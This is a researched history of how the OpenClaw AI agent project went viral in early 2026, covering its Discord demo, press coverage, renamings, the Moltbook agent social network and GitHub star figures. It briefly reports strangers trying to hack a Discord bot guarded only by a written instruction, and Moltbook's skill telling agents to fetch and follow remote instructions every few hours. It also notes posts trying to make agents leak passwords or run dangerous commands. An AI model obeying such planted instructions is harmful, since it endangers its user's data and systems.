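Krause discovered OpenClaw because Steinberger added him to a group chat. In the early weeks, adding people to a group chat worked better than advertising the software. Steinberger's projects usually got a response on Twitter (now X), but when he posted about OpenClaw there, the response was "very muted", he recalled in TBPN's *Full Interview* (2026), recorded for a technology talk show. His friends wanted it as soon as they saw it. When he told the non-technical ones that it wasn't for them yet, "they got mad", according to The AI Corner, a newsletter that wrote up a talk he later gave at the startup investor Y Combinator.

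### The bot on a public server

Steinberger didn't want to show the agent to strangers on WhatsApp, because he would have had to give them his phone number. A contributor known as Shadow had sent him a pull request that connected the software to Discord, where people can join a public server under a nickname. Steinberger told Fridman that he hesitated because he was building a WhatsApp relay, but accepted the change because he thought Discord could be a good way to show people the agent. Clawdis' *Discord (Bot API)* (2025), a documentation page added to the repository on 15 December, supports this part of the story by describing the connection as ready for private messages and text channels.

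Around New Year he put his own agent on Discord. He had not yet built a sandbox to limit what it could reach, so the main protection was a written instruction. He told Fridman that the instruction was to listen only to him, but in the Y Combinator talk he said it was not to take dangerous actions unless he had asked for them. The second version fits better with the fact that the agent then chatted with everybody.

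On Discord, people could experience the agent without installing anything. They watched Steinberger use it to work on its own code, and some tried to hack it. When they pasted in huge blocks of code, it answered "I'm not reading this", according to Stellar Moments' *Peter Steinberger* (2026), a summary of his interview with OpenAI. He thinks this was when people grasped the idea, because the software almost "needs to be experienced".

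One night he stayed up until 7 a.m. watching people attack the bot, then pressed Control-C to stop the program and went to bed. But he had forgotten that it ran as a launch daemon, a background process that macOS can restart automatically, and it came back within about five seconds. He slept for ten hours and woke to around 800 messages. He told the Y Combinator audience that he read everything and found that nothing had happened, "but this was the moment, where it went viral".

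This story relies on Steinberger's memory. His two accounts agree on the restart and the number of messages, but in one he says the bot answered all 800, and in the other he says only that they were waiting for him. The date is less certain, though the night of 31 December is a reasonable guess. He mentioned 1 January to Fridman just after describing the Discord bot, and Summify's *Peter Steinberger*, an automated summary of the Y Combinator talk, puts the episode around New Year's Eve. That summary is not strong evidence, because it seems to confuse OpenAI with Anthropic elsewhere.

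"Viral" also overstates what happened that night. A few dozen people could have produced 800 messages, and the software, then still called CLAWDIS, didn't get wide attention until more than three weeks later. The Discord server matters more as the place where Steinberger found a demonstration that worked.

### Videos, posts on X and a long review

Steinberger told Fridman that his first "real influencer" appeared at about the same time and made videos about the software. The transcript gives the name as "dachitze", which is probably garbled, so this account is hard to check. A later video is better documented. SolaScript's *Clawdbot* (2026), a blog post from 30 January, describes a review by Matt from Forward Future Live, who spent a weekend testing the software and decided it was what Siri should have been. Matt also used it to collect posts from X and draft outlines for the video.

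By then many users on X were describing what their agents had done. On 22 January the blogger Tsai collected several of these posts in *Clawdbot* (2026). Conrad Sasheen wrote that he was walking his dog while his agent, which he messaged on Telegram, worked with Codex on his computer. Dave Morin wrote that after "a few weeks" with the software, he felt he was living in the future for the first time since the launch of ChatGPT. Morin must therefore have started by early January, which fits Steinberger's account of when interest began to grow.

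Clawdbot's home page displayed similar posts from X as endorsements, so someone who followed a link there from X would have found more praise. In one post, a user said his agent had misread his reply and accidentally started a fight with the insurer Lemonade, which then reexamined his case instead of rejecting it. The project chose these posts, so they are better evidence of how it advertised itself than of ordinary use.

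Viticci of MacStories also heard about the software this way. He kept seeing people he followed mention it and eventually "gave in to peer pressure". He published his review on 20 January under the original title *Clawdbot showed me what the future of personal AI assistants looks like* (2026). Its role in spreading the word is the best documented, because other writers named it when they passed the news on. Tsai quoted it two days later. On 26 January Gruber recommended it as the first thing that had really helped him start to understand the software, and wrote that interest was "skyrocketing". Newton's Platformer column begins with him reading the review and knowing he was "in trouble", since he can rarely resist new software.

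Viticci, Tsai and Gruber all write mostly about Apple, and Steinberger was already well known in that world. Viticci introduced him as someone longtime MacStories readers should recognise. Under Tsai's post, one commenter asked whether the enthusiasts were "serious people or just bloggers", and another replied that Steinberger was a respected developer who had built the best PDF library for phones. Romain Huet, the OpenAI employee who interviewed him, had also known his work since 2011. Steinberger fairly described the project to TBPN as "one dude sitting at home having fun", but his former company had sold its software to other developers. An unknown programmer with the same bot would probably have waited much longer for such a long and friendly review.

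### Hacker News and the press

Interest grew quickly over the weekend of 24 and 25 January. Creative Collaboration's *Clawdbot AI assistant* (2026), an explainer dated Monday 26 January, says it went "from a simmer to a roar" and that online chatter went viral, at least by the standards of open-source AI tools. TBPN also covered the software that Monday, and TBPN Digest's *Clawdbot goes viral* (2026) calls it "the Napster moment for AI agents", after the file-sharing program that unsettled the music industry.

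OpenClaw also did well on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where readers vote for links they like. KuzeyAbi's *Clawdbot* (2026), which linked to the code on 26 January, got 405 points and 261 comments. philip1209's *Clawdbot Renames to Moltbot* (2026), posted the next day about the first name change, got 249 points and 227 comments. ed's *OpenClaw – Moltbot Renamed Again* (2026), posted on 30 January, did better than either, with 666 points and 381 comments.

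Comment counts are only a rough guide to interest in the software, because much of the second thread is an argument about trademark law and whether Kellogg, which owns Eggo waffles, had a good case against a food truck called L'Eggo My Eggroll. Some readers had also heard of the software before they saw it on Hacker News. One commenter on 26 January had installed it on a home server a couple of days earlier.

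By 31 January, at least one reader wanted better evidence than the many "mind-boggling stories" they had read. In a post titled *Any real OpenClaw (Clawd Bot/Molt Bot) users?*, cvhc asked what real users had experienced. The post got 51 points in about an hour, so many other people seem to have wondered too.

Late on 27 January, after a difficult day of renaming, Steinberger gave TBPN his first public interview since the surge. His Discord server was growing faster than he could manage. At first he pasted questions from it into Codex one at a time and posted the answers. When that became too slow, he copied in the whole channel and asked Codex to deal with the 20 most common questions. One host said that interest had spread to people on Instagram who didn't seem to follow technology.

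Business Insider also covered the software, in an article that relied partly on posts from X. On 28 January, Slashdot's *'Clawdbot' Has AI Techies Buying Mac Minis* passed that article on to another large audience of programmers, who got some of the same enthusiasm third-hand. Scientific American quoted Viticci again, from Mastodon, where he called the agent on his Mac mini "the most fun and productive experience I've had with AI in a while". Several writers depended on the same few enthusiasts, so the coverage looks broader than it was.

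On 30 January the programmer Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, called OpenClaw "the hottest project in AI right now" and found its adoption remarkable given how awkward it was to set up. Steinberger announced the same day that the project had drawn two million visitors in one week, a figure Tsai repeated in *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026). Steinberger did not break the figure down by source, so it doesn't show whether X, MacStories, Hacker News or the press sent the most visitors.

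### The rush to buy Mac minis

People were buying Mac minis to run OpenClaw, a free program that would also work on many machines they already owned. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, posted "Mac mini ordered" on X. Business Insider, citing Google Trends, reported that US searches for "Mac Mini" had jumped over the previous four days.

People had sensible reasons to want a separate machine. Even an agent with broad access can read or delete only the files it can reach, and Viticci chose a Mac mini that was not his main computer. In *The hottest Apple product right now isn’t what you think*, a CNN story from spring 2026, Eadicicco adds that the Mac mini was small, fairly cheap at $599, and sold without a screen, which the agent didn't need. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that anyone who wanted the agent to use iMessage, Apple's messaging service, needed a Mac that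 was always on.

Many buyers also liked the idea of running the language model at home. Macs are good at this because their graphics processors share the computer's main memory, which leaves room for larger models. But most users sent their requests to models run by companies such as Anthropic, and one Slashdot commenter noted that OpenClaw itself would run on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer, with 2 GB of memory. On Hacker News, someone called it silly to spend $600 when a $50 Raspberry Pi would do. Another replied that a used Mac mini cost $200 and worked as soon as you plugged it in.

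Steinberger tried to discourage the craze for Mac minis. "Please don't buy a Mac Mini," he wrote, suggesting Amazon's free cloud servers instead. By 26 January, the project's FAQ had an entry on whether users needed a Mac mini. The AI Corner later described it as a computer he had been recommending, which doesn't fit these warnings. Steinberger's own agent, though, ran on a Mac Studio, a larger and much more expensive desktop, with 512 GB of memory for experiments with local models. He told TBPN that it was "a little bit of a princess".

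Accounts from shops suggest that OpenClaw may have raised sales of the Mac mini. On 21 February, Willison (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*, quoted Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just bought one. The shop assistant had told him they were "selling like hotcakes and everyone is confused". An Apple Store employee in New York described the Mac mini as an "OpenClaw machine" to Matt Shumer, one of the users in Eadicicco's story. By then, some versions took 10 to 12 weeks to arrive.

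The sales figures are less helpful:

| Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|
| Mac mini shipments grew by double digits in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia | OpenClaw only appeared in late November 2025 |
| Apple's Mac revenue rose 5.7% year over year in January–March 2026 | This covers every Mac, including laptops |
| Apple raised the starting price from $599 to $799 by early May 2026 | A shortage of chips also contributed |

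The revenue figure comes from MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Breaking 2Q 2026 Results* (2026), which lists much faster growth for the iPhone, at 21.7%. Apple doesn't publish sales for each model. The company raised the Mac Mini's starting price by dropping the cheapest version, which had sold out at most outlets (Welch and Gurman, *Apple raises Mac Mini’s starting price to $799*, 2026).

Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, gave the best evidence on 30 April. He attributed the shortages of the Mac mini and Mac Studio mainly to a limited supply of advanced chips, but added that demand was higher than expected because customers had recognised them as good platforms for "AI and agentic tools" faster than Apple had predicted. He didn't name OpenClaw in those remarks, and by then it had many imitators.

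A fairly small craze could have produced the scenes in the shops. The TBPN hosts roughly estimated that Apple sold 250,000 to 700,000 Mac minis a year, or about 5,000 to 13,000 a week worldwide. If that is right, shop staff would easily notice a few thousand extra buyers, but those sales would barely change Apple's total revenue. OpenClaw probably led some people to buy Mac minis, but the evidence doesn't show how many.

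The Mac minis people used to run OpenClaw were useful publicity because a small silver box on a kitchen counter is easy to photograph. Etsy sellers offered Mac mini stands shaped like a lobster's arm. The app developer Clément Sauvage, who ran OpenClaw on three Mac minis, made a collectible pin of a lobster sitting on a Mac mini.

### The Super Bowl, Lex Fridman and OpenAI

The company ai.com advertised during the Super Bowl on 8 February, and its founder, Kris Marszalek, called the product "the world’s first easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw". Marszalek had paid $70 million for the web address. A week later, Willison (2026) described the advert as "extremely vague" and found that visitors to the site could only reserve a username. Few viewers can have learned much about OpenClaw from the advert, but it is evidence that the name already had commercial value little more than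 a week after Steinberger announced it.

Fridman's long interview came out while Steinberger was still considering offers from major companies. In his introduction, Fridman compared "the OpenClaw moment" to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 and the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, though some enthusiasm is to be expected from a host introducing his guest. The interview gave a general technology audience the whole story in one place, covering the one-hour prototype, the voice message in Marrakesh and the public Discord bot in its first 20 minutes.

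Steinberger's announcement on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI brought the project coverage in the business press and gave OpenAI a reason to promote him. On 24 February, the company released Huet's interview with Steinberger, recorded just before he joined. Stellar Moments interpreted the timing as a recruitment message. The hire can't explain the original surge, because OpenClaw already had 196,000 stars when Willison wrote about it on 15 February, shortly before he learned of the move.

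By 21 February the name was spreading even among people who were wary of the software. Karpathy was uneasy about running OpenClaw but loved the concept, and used "Claws" for similar agents in general. He listed NanoClaw, zeroclaw, ironclaw and picoclaw, and was especially interested in NanoClaw because its core was only about 4,000 lines of code, short enough for him to understand. Willison thought "claw" was becoming the standard term for an agent that runs on personal hardware, takes messages through chat apps and schedules its own tasks, and he noted that the term already had an emoji, the lobster.

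## Did the name changes and Moltbook add to the attention?

The dates only partly support the idea that the name changes and Moltbook explain OpenClaw's popularity. It was already growing very fast on 26 January 2026, when its name was still Clawdbot. Over the next four days, Steinberger renamed it twice, strangers took several of its old account names, and Moltbook opened and made international news. Even people who would never install an AI agent could enjoy these stories.

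### Anthropic's request

Steinberger loved the name Clawdbot, which was short and catchy and had a matching web address. Three days before he gave it up, he said on a podcast that he thought it was "legally viable" and that he had found "no trademark for this", according to Secure Your Trademark's *Anthropic Forces “Clawdbot” to Rebrand as “Moltbot”*. The problem was that "Clawd" and "Claude" sound the same, which a search for the exact spelling would have missed.

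He told Fridman that Anthropic first sent a very friendly email from an employee instead of a lawyer's letter. On X, he wrote more bluntly that Anthropic had "forced" him to rename the account. Dropping the "d" to make "Clawbot" wasn't an option either.

Accounts of what happened next differ. According to the lore page for Moltbot, the email arrived at 5 a.m. on 27 January, community members gathered on Discord and proposed hundreds of names, and by 6:14 Steinberger had settled on Moltbot. Steinberger told Fridman that he asked Anthropic for two days because he needed matching web domains and account names, and that he went two nights without sleep. He then learned from a second email that the lawyers were getting uneasy, and chose Moltbot because he already had the domains for it.

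The two versions are fairly consistent if the 5 a.m. email was the second one. That would put the first email at about 25 January, just after the podcast. The Discord vote's influence is less clear. In his announcement on the OpenClaw site, Steinberger credits a "chaotic 5am Discord brainstorm" with the name, but members could suggest hundreds of names and he had domains for very few.

### Five seconds

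Crypto speculators were pestering Steinberger before the renaming. People had created tokens named after his project and kept urging him to claim a share of the fees. Anyone can create such a token cheaply, and its price may rise if buyers think it is really connected to the project. Steinberger told Fridman that someone spammed the Discord server about every half hour, and that he could barely find posts by real users in his X notifications. He called it the worst online harassment he had experienced.

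The project's old account names were valuable to these people because its followers trusted those names. To keep the old name on X, Steinberger had to rename the main account and immediately give the old name to a spare one. He had the two accounts open in separate browser windows, and in the five seconds or so it took him to move the mouse between them, someone using a script took the name. The account was soon promoting tokens and distributing malware.

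He then renamed his personal GitHub account by mistake, and someone took that name too in the 30 seconds or so before he noticed. On npm, he had reserved the new account but not the main package, and someone claimed the package during his upload, which took about a minute. Friends at X and GitHub helped him recover. GitHub took a few hours, partly because of bugs in its own system, and X took about a day.

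A token called CLAWD reached a market value of US$16 million, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. That figure is the price multiplied by the number of tokens, so buyers may have put in much less. Steinberger called the token a scam and wrote that he would "never do a coin". Other people created GitHub profiles to pose as Clawdbot's head of engineering.

On the lore page, Steinberger watches all this and comments "this is cinema". He told Fridman that he was close to crying and nearly deleted the project. He remembered thinking, "I did show you the future, you build it." He kept it because other people had contributed their time and had plans for it.

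### A secret third name

Anthropic's request led to the name Moltbot, not to OpenClaw as Fridman says in his introduction. Steinberger changed the name again because he didn't like Moltbot. After thinking of "OpenClaw", he called Altman to check that OpenAI wouldn't object to it.

This time he planned the move in secret. He and a few contributors listed every account name they needed to reserve, and he made up decoy names. He kept reloading X to see whether anyone had mentioned OpenClaw. The X handle had been unused since 2016 but still belonged to someone, so he paid $10,000 for a business account that let him claim it. He estimated that the secrecy alone took him about ten hours.

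Almost everything worked on 30 January, though someone copied the website to distribute malware. Steinberger also had to hand the old domains to Anthropic and wasn't allowed to redirect visitors to the new site. He expected people who followed an old Clawdbot link to reach an error page, or to search for the name and find a malicious copy.

The renamings probably attracted some visitors to the project and lost it others. On 28 January, Rudra (2026) covered the trademark request, the hijacked accounts and the project's security holes in *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?* These events gave Rudra a story, but even the headline reflected the confusion over the name.

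### How an agent joined Moltbook

Moltbook opened the day after the first renaming and based its name on the new one. Willison described it as Facebook for your "Molt", a short-lived term for an OpenClaw assistant. According to Weidener and colleagues, Schlicht said his agent had built the whole site without any human-written code. The site's topic pages are called submolts. Humans were welcome to read the site but were not supposed to post.

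An OpenClaw user could join by sending their agent a link to Moltbook's skill. The agent downloaded the files, registered an account and sent back a "claim" link, and the user then posted on X to prove ownership. This publicized Moltbook, because everyone who completed the process told their followers about it.

The skill also had the agent add an item to its heartbeat checklist, which was to fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook every four hours or more and follow them. Willison pointed out that users were trusting that the site's owner wouldn't abuse this and that nobody would break into the site.

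Many of the posts were about consciousness and identity, which Willison called "the expected science fiction slop". He preferred the practical ones. One agent explained how it had learned to control its user's Android phone remotely, and had tested this by scrolling through TikTok. Another reported that whenever it tried to explain the PlayStation 2's copy protection, its text came out corrupted. Willison thought it had probably run into Anthropic's content filter. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) quotes an agent that had turned a doctor's daily medical newsletter into a podcast for his commute.

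### Crustafarianism

The lobster religion appeared on Moltbook's second day. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced it to a post from 20:40 UTC on 29 January, which announced that the Church of Molt was open and "63 Prophet seats remain". According to *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), the religion has five tenets and a lobster god called Lorb, and its beliefs include that consciousness is a kind of moulting and that memory survives through backups of SOUL.md.

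OpenClaw's documentation had contained a lobster creed and "sacred texts" since December, and the phrase "new shell, same lobster soul" appeared on the lore page on 27 January. A language model that had read any of this could easily have produced a lobster church, and so could a person making a joke. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network analysis, reports that Moltbook did little or nothing to check whether an agent or a person was running an account.

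Crustafarianism got much more attention in the news than on Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues found that its submolt had 51 subscribers and 153 posts, about one in every 900 of the 137,485 posts on the site over nine days.

### Why the screenshots travelled

Moltbook posts made good screenshots because they were short and needed little explanation. Even an ordinary complaint became interesting when readers were told an AI had written it. Many posts also resembled science fiction, with machines founding a religion or discussing a secret language. Li quotes Elon Musk calling the site "the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI progress escapes human control. Karpathy called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

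The screenshots gave a misleading picture of the site. Zhang and colleagues searched the posts for keywords and classified 9.92% as pro-human and only 0.47% as anti-human. Keyword searches are crude, but the errors would have to be very large to reverse a ratio of 21 to 1. People sharing screenshots chose the alarming posts, and some also had something to sell. Li mentions a token that rose 1,800% on the excitement, and reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, found that several of the most viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

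Steinberger thought Moltbook was art, or "the finest slop" (slop is low-quality AI-generated content). He found it just before going to bed and read it for another hour, although he was tired. When a reporter called him about the end of the world, he said Moltbook was "just really fine slop". He assumed that some of the most sinister posts came from people who had told their agents to write about a secret plan because it was funny. Fridman said that humans had prompted most of the dramatic posts.

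### How much did humans write?

People could shape what appeared on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that an agent's owner writes the files that set its personality, beliefs and posting rules. An owner could also tell the agent what to post, or post directly through the interface that agents used. For a time, security was so poor that outsiders could post as any agent. Li cites the security firm Wiz's finding that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 agents per account.

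Li tried to separate agents acting alone from those prompted by a person. An agent that posts only at its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person prompts it at irregular times. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by their mean, so a higher score means less regular posting. The data covered 226,938 posts from 14 days, but only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed for the calculation. Li classed the 15.3% of these accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

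Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had gone viral, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans. None of these first posts came from an account that clearly posted at regular intervals. One theme, the phrase "my human", came from Moltbook's own skill file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a society of machines had woken up by itself, but the percentages are less reliable. An agent can post irregularly without prompting if its computer goes to sleep or if it often finds nothing worth posting. Li's main check was a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, and Li took this to mean that human-operated agents came back first.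 But Li contradicts this elsewhere, attributing a rise in regular accounts over the next few days to heartbeat-driven agents that had needed no reconnecting and returned before the humans did.

Other evidence suggests that people were closely involved. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, even though agents don't need to sleep. Agents running on laptops would produce some of the same pattern, because they stop when their owners close the laptops at night.

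### What the agents did with each other

The agents answered quickly but rarely had conversations. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from the site's first three and a half days. Half of the posts that got a comment had one within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments got no reply. Over a third of all messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates, including an advert for a Trump-themed token, accounted for 16.1%.

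Agents seldom replied back to each other either. Holtz found that when one agent had replied to another, there was about a 20% chance that the second had ever replied to the first. Zhang and colleagues put the figure at 4.1% and Li at about 1%. The samples and definitions differ, but all three figures are lower than those for the human social networks the researchers cite.

Votes were also a poor guide to what agents liked. According to Li, four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the first part of the data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, so a script was almost certainly running them. Zhang and colleagues list posts by three of the four accounts among the four highest-scoring on the site, including "Awakening to Autonomy". At least some of the accounts that seemed to be rebellious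 agents therefore appear to have been part of an ordinary spam operation.

10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from 17 days and labelled 18.28% harmful. Most of these were manipulative or insulting, though the researchers warn that the manipulative category probably included too many posts. Only 1.48% of all posts were explicitly malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords or get agents to run dangerous commands.

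Steinberger told Fridman that Moltbook was varied because OpenClaw users gave their agents different personalities during setup. The research mostly contradicts him. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that agents' stated identities rarely predicted their behaviour and that their vocabulary was uniform, which it attributes to the underlying models. Changes to Moltbook's instructions had a much larger effect on how much the agents posted and commented.

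### Did any of this make OpenClaw grow?

OpenClaw's star count can be compared with these dates. BestHub's *When OpenClaw Overtook React* gives 26 January as the day with the most new stars, 25,310. BestHub is careless with some other figures, but this one is consistent with the total of 31,795 on the project's GitHub page that day. The table combines the star counts with daily post counts from Moltbook. The post counts come from Holtz up to 30 January and from Chen and colleagues after that.

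| Date | Event | Posts on Moltbook that day | OpenClaw's total stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Record day for new stars | None | 31,795 |
| 27 January | Clawdbot becomes Moltbot | 1 | – |
| 28 January | Moltbook launches | 44 | – |
| 29 January | First Crustafarian post | About 400 | – |
| 30 January | Moltbot becomes OpenClaw | About 7,400 | Over 114,000 |
| 31 January | Moltbook's busiest day before the February spam | 38,732 | – |
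| 15 February | Day after Steinberger announces his move to OpenAI | About 4,000 | 196,000 |

The first renaming can't have caused the record day, because it happened the day after. Moltbook also came too late to explain most of the first 100,000 stars. When Willison wrote about it on 30 January, its home page showed 3,130 posts, and OpenClaw already had over 114,000 stars.

OpenClaw's growth slowed after Willison's post. It gained about 82,000 stars in the four days before the post and another 82,000 in the 16 days up to 15 February, when Willison (2026) gave the later total. The average daily gain fell by about three quarters while Moltbook was at its most famous. Moltbook may still have slowed the decline, since a surge like the one in late January usually fades. But the star count can't separate Moltbook's effect from those of the Super Bowl advert, Fridman's interview and the news about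 OpenAI, which all came in the same two weeks.

The days from 27 to 29 January are the hardest to interpret, because tens of thousands of people starred the project while the trademark dispute and the stolen accounts were in the news. Some of them must have heard of it through that coverage, but others would have come anyway, because interest was already rising steeply. On Hacker News, the thread about the first renaming got fewer points than the previous day's thread about the software, which is weak evidence that the controversy wasn't the main reason for the interest.

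OpenClaw's growth also helped cause these events. Steinberger said Anthropic's email arrived "just when it exploded", and the token sellers wanted his account names because the project was popular. Moltbook filled up quickly because thousands of people already had an agent they could send there. Even if the events had all resulted from OpenClaw's growth and added nothing to it, they would still have roughly coincided with the surge.

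Moltbook's home page had a link to OpenClaw's site for people who didn't have an agent yet. Nobody seems to have published how many people followed it. Wiz found 17,000 human accounts on Moltbook, which is a rough upper limit on how many of its participants could have been new OpenClaw users at that point. Many of them must have been using OpenClaw already. Moltbook's total effect could be larger, though, because spectators could also have starred or installed OpenClaw without sending an agent to Moltbook.

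Moltbook's popularity faded within weeks. Chen and colleagues analysed 231,080 posts and found that the average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 up to 6 February to 8.3 over the next three days, and to 1.7 by mid-February. The site had deleted tens of thousands of spam posts by then, but the discussion didn't recover. *Star History Monthly Feb 2026* (Adela, 2026) reports that OpenClaw passed 199,000 stars at about the same time. That total doesn't show that interest in the software outlasted interest in Moltbook, because people rarely remove a star and the total would have stayed high even if interest had collapsed.

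The name changes and Moltbook probably widened an existing surge of attention rather than starting it. They brought in people who cared about trademark fights or machine consciousness, but not all of this attention helped the project. People filled Steinberger's inbox with messages in capital letters, begging him to shut Moltbook down, although he didn't run it.

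## How fast did the project grow, and what do the figures measure?

OpenClaw's GitHub star count is the best evidence of how fast it grew, because GitHub shows the total on every project's page and people recorded it repeatedly. Figures that might show how many people used the software (website visitors, installations, monthly users) are harder to check.

### The star count, date by date

Counts from before the surge are scarce. BestHub reports that the project reached 1,000 stars on 24 January, two months after Steinberger published the code. NoCodeAPI's *Clawdbot Trend Analysis*, which an AI system compiled from posts on X, gives an undated count of 9,700 stars and 1,300 forks. That count is probably from 25 or 26 January, because the project's GitHub page showed 31,795 stars on the 26th and BestHub reports 25,310 new stars that day.

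Later counts are easier to date. Fortune (2026) reported more than 145,000 stars by early February. Fridman mentioned 175,000 in his interview with Steinberger and 180,000 in the introduction, which he probably recorded afterwards. Tianzhou, in *OpenClaw Surpasses Linux to Become the 14th Most-Starred GitHub Project*, reported more than 224,000 on Star History, a site that charts GitHub stars. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, a paper that classifies AI agents, date that milestone to 24 February at the latest. Griffiths, in *OpenClaw Just Passed React*, got an exact number from GitHub's own data on 2 March. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* gives a count from 26 August.

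| Date | Stars | Source | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | 1,000 | BestHub | – |
| 26 January | 31,795 | The project's GitHub page | – |
| 30 January | Over 114,000 | Willison | 20,600 |
| Early February | Over 145,000 | Fortune | – |
| About 11 February | 175,000–180,000 | Fridman | – |
| 15 February | 196,000 | Willison | 5,100 |
| By 24 February | Over 224,000 | Tianzhou | – |
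| 2 March | 247,191 | Griffiths | 3,400 |
| 26 August | About 388,000 | GitHub | 800 |

The averages start from 26 January and skip rows that have no average, most of which have only rough dates. From 30 January to 2 March, the project gained an average of about 4,300 stars a day. The average is about 4,700 if the starting count is the rounded "over 100,000" in Steinberger's announcement on the OpenClaw site. Neither figure describes a typical day, because the rate kept falling. By the autumn it was about 80 a day, according to Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026).

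### 710 stars an hour

The most quoted figure for the surge is 710 stars an hour, or 17,084 a day, which Li and colleagues call unprecedented on GitHub. BestHub repeats the hourly figure but wrongly converts it to 1,667 a day, about a tenth of the correct number. Other accounts report a gain of 34,000 stars in 48 hours, or a rise from 9,000 to 60,000 in 72 hours, both about 17,000 a day. These figures appear to be one measurement expressed over different periods, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

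Sources disagree about when this happened. Li and colleagues put it in the 48 hours after the final renaming, which they date to 29 January, and describe the star count as nearly flat for most of the month before. But the project already had 31,795 stars on 26 January. They also list 60,000 stars as a milestone for 2 February, three days after Willison saw more than 114,000. The 72-hour version of the claim suggests an earlier start, because it begins at 9,000 stars and the count can only have been near 9,000 on about 25 or 26 January.

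The surge therefore ran from about 26 to 30 January, and for most of that time the software was called Clawdbot or Moltbot. Li and colleagues may have used a tracker that followed the repository by name, such as Trendshift, whose record of OpenClaw's place on GitHub's trending list begins on 29 January.

The figure of 17,084 stars in a day probably wasn't the peak either. The average over those four days was higher, and BestHub's figure for 26 January comes to more than 1,000 stars an hour. A complete daily series would be better evidence than BestHub, but the counts before and after the surge are reliable enough to show its size.

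### React, Linux and a protest about working hours

Most comparisons were with React, a library from 2013 that programmers use to build web pages. React had 243,438 stars on 2 March, an average of about 51 a day over its existence. OpenClaw had averaged about 2,500 a day by then, and had passed React around the beginning of the month. Tianzhou rounded the total up to "250K+" in *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub*.

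Some of the other comparisons are careless. Li and colleagues write that the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, needed about 30 years to reach 100,000 stars, but Griffiths points out that GitHub only opened in 2008 and introduced stars in August 2012. *OpenClaw Surpasses React as GitHub's Most-Starred Software Project*, a post promoting an OpenClaw hosting service, states that the software gained 190,000 stars in its first 14 days of viral growth, but two weeks after 26 January the total was still below 180,000.

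GitHub has also grown since React started, and Griffiths estimates that OpenClaw could draw on four to five times as many users. Even divided by five, OpenClaw's average was about ten times React's.

Projects that also went viral are a fairer comparison. Auto-GPT reached about 150,000 stars in its first few months and then levelled off. The closest match is 996.ICU, a repository that Chinese programmers set up in 2019 to protest against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. It reached 250,000 stars in about three months. Griffiths considers OpenClaw faster, but OpenClaw took 98 days to reach 247,191 stars, which is about the same pace. OpenClaw stands out for how late its growth came, with about 215,000 of those stars added in the last five weeks.

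The protest also shows that a star doesn't necessarily mean someone uses a project, since 996.ICU contained no software to install. Only seven of the 20 most-starred repositories in Griffiths's list contained installable software. Most of the others were tutorials and collections of links, led by build-your-own-x with 470,000 stars, nearly twice OpenClaw's total. Griffiths, who runs OpenClaw and is very enthusiastic about it, admits to starring repositories without ever opening them.

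Li and colleagues give a good example of the gap between stars and use. LangGraph, a toolkit for programmers who build agents, had about a twelfth as many stars as OpenClaw in spring 2026, but 400 companies were running it in their products or operations. The researchers contrast this with OpenClaw's "zero Fortune 500 customers", which is a little unfair because OpenClaw is free and a company could use it without becoming anyone's customer.

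### Were the stars real?

People can buy GitHub stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024) describes three sources: automated accounts, people hired to click, and exchanges where users star each other's projects for a reward. Sellers keep changing their methods to avoid detection. GitHub doesn't preserve deleted users, so later investigators may be unable to examine some suspicious accounts.

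Nobody seems to have published a test for fake stars on OpenClaw. Its forks offer a rough check, because someone who buys only stars gets no forks. The project had about 13 forks per 100 stars at the undated count of 9,700 stars. The ratio was 14 per 100 on 30 January, after more than 100,000 further stars, and 21 by late August. It should have dropped sharply if fake stars had made up most of the surge.

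This is weak evidence, since people can automate forks too and contributors normally make one before proposing a change. The people selling tokens in late January also had a reason to make the project look even more popular. But stars surged at the same time as the website drew heavy traffic, Hacker News users discussed the project at length and many newcomers joined the Discord. Most of the stars were probably genuine, though several thousand fakes could easily have gone unnoticed.

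Steinberger ended his 30 January announcement by asking people to star the project. Adela reports that he also put the Star History chart in the README, where visitors could see how many others had already done so.

### Visitors, installations and users

Steinberger's figure of two million website visitors in one week includes people who read one page and left, and he didn't say whether someone who visited on a phone and again on a laptop counted twice. By early March, the hosting company's post cited "over 2 million weekly visitors", which suggests steady traffic but may be a rewording of the January record.

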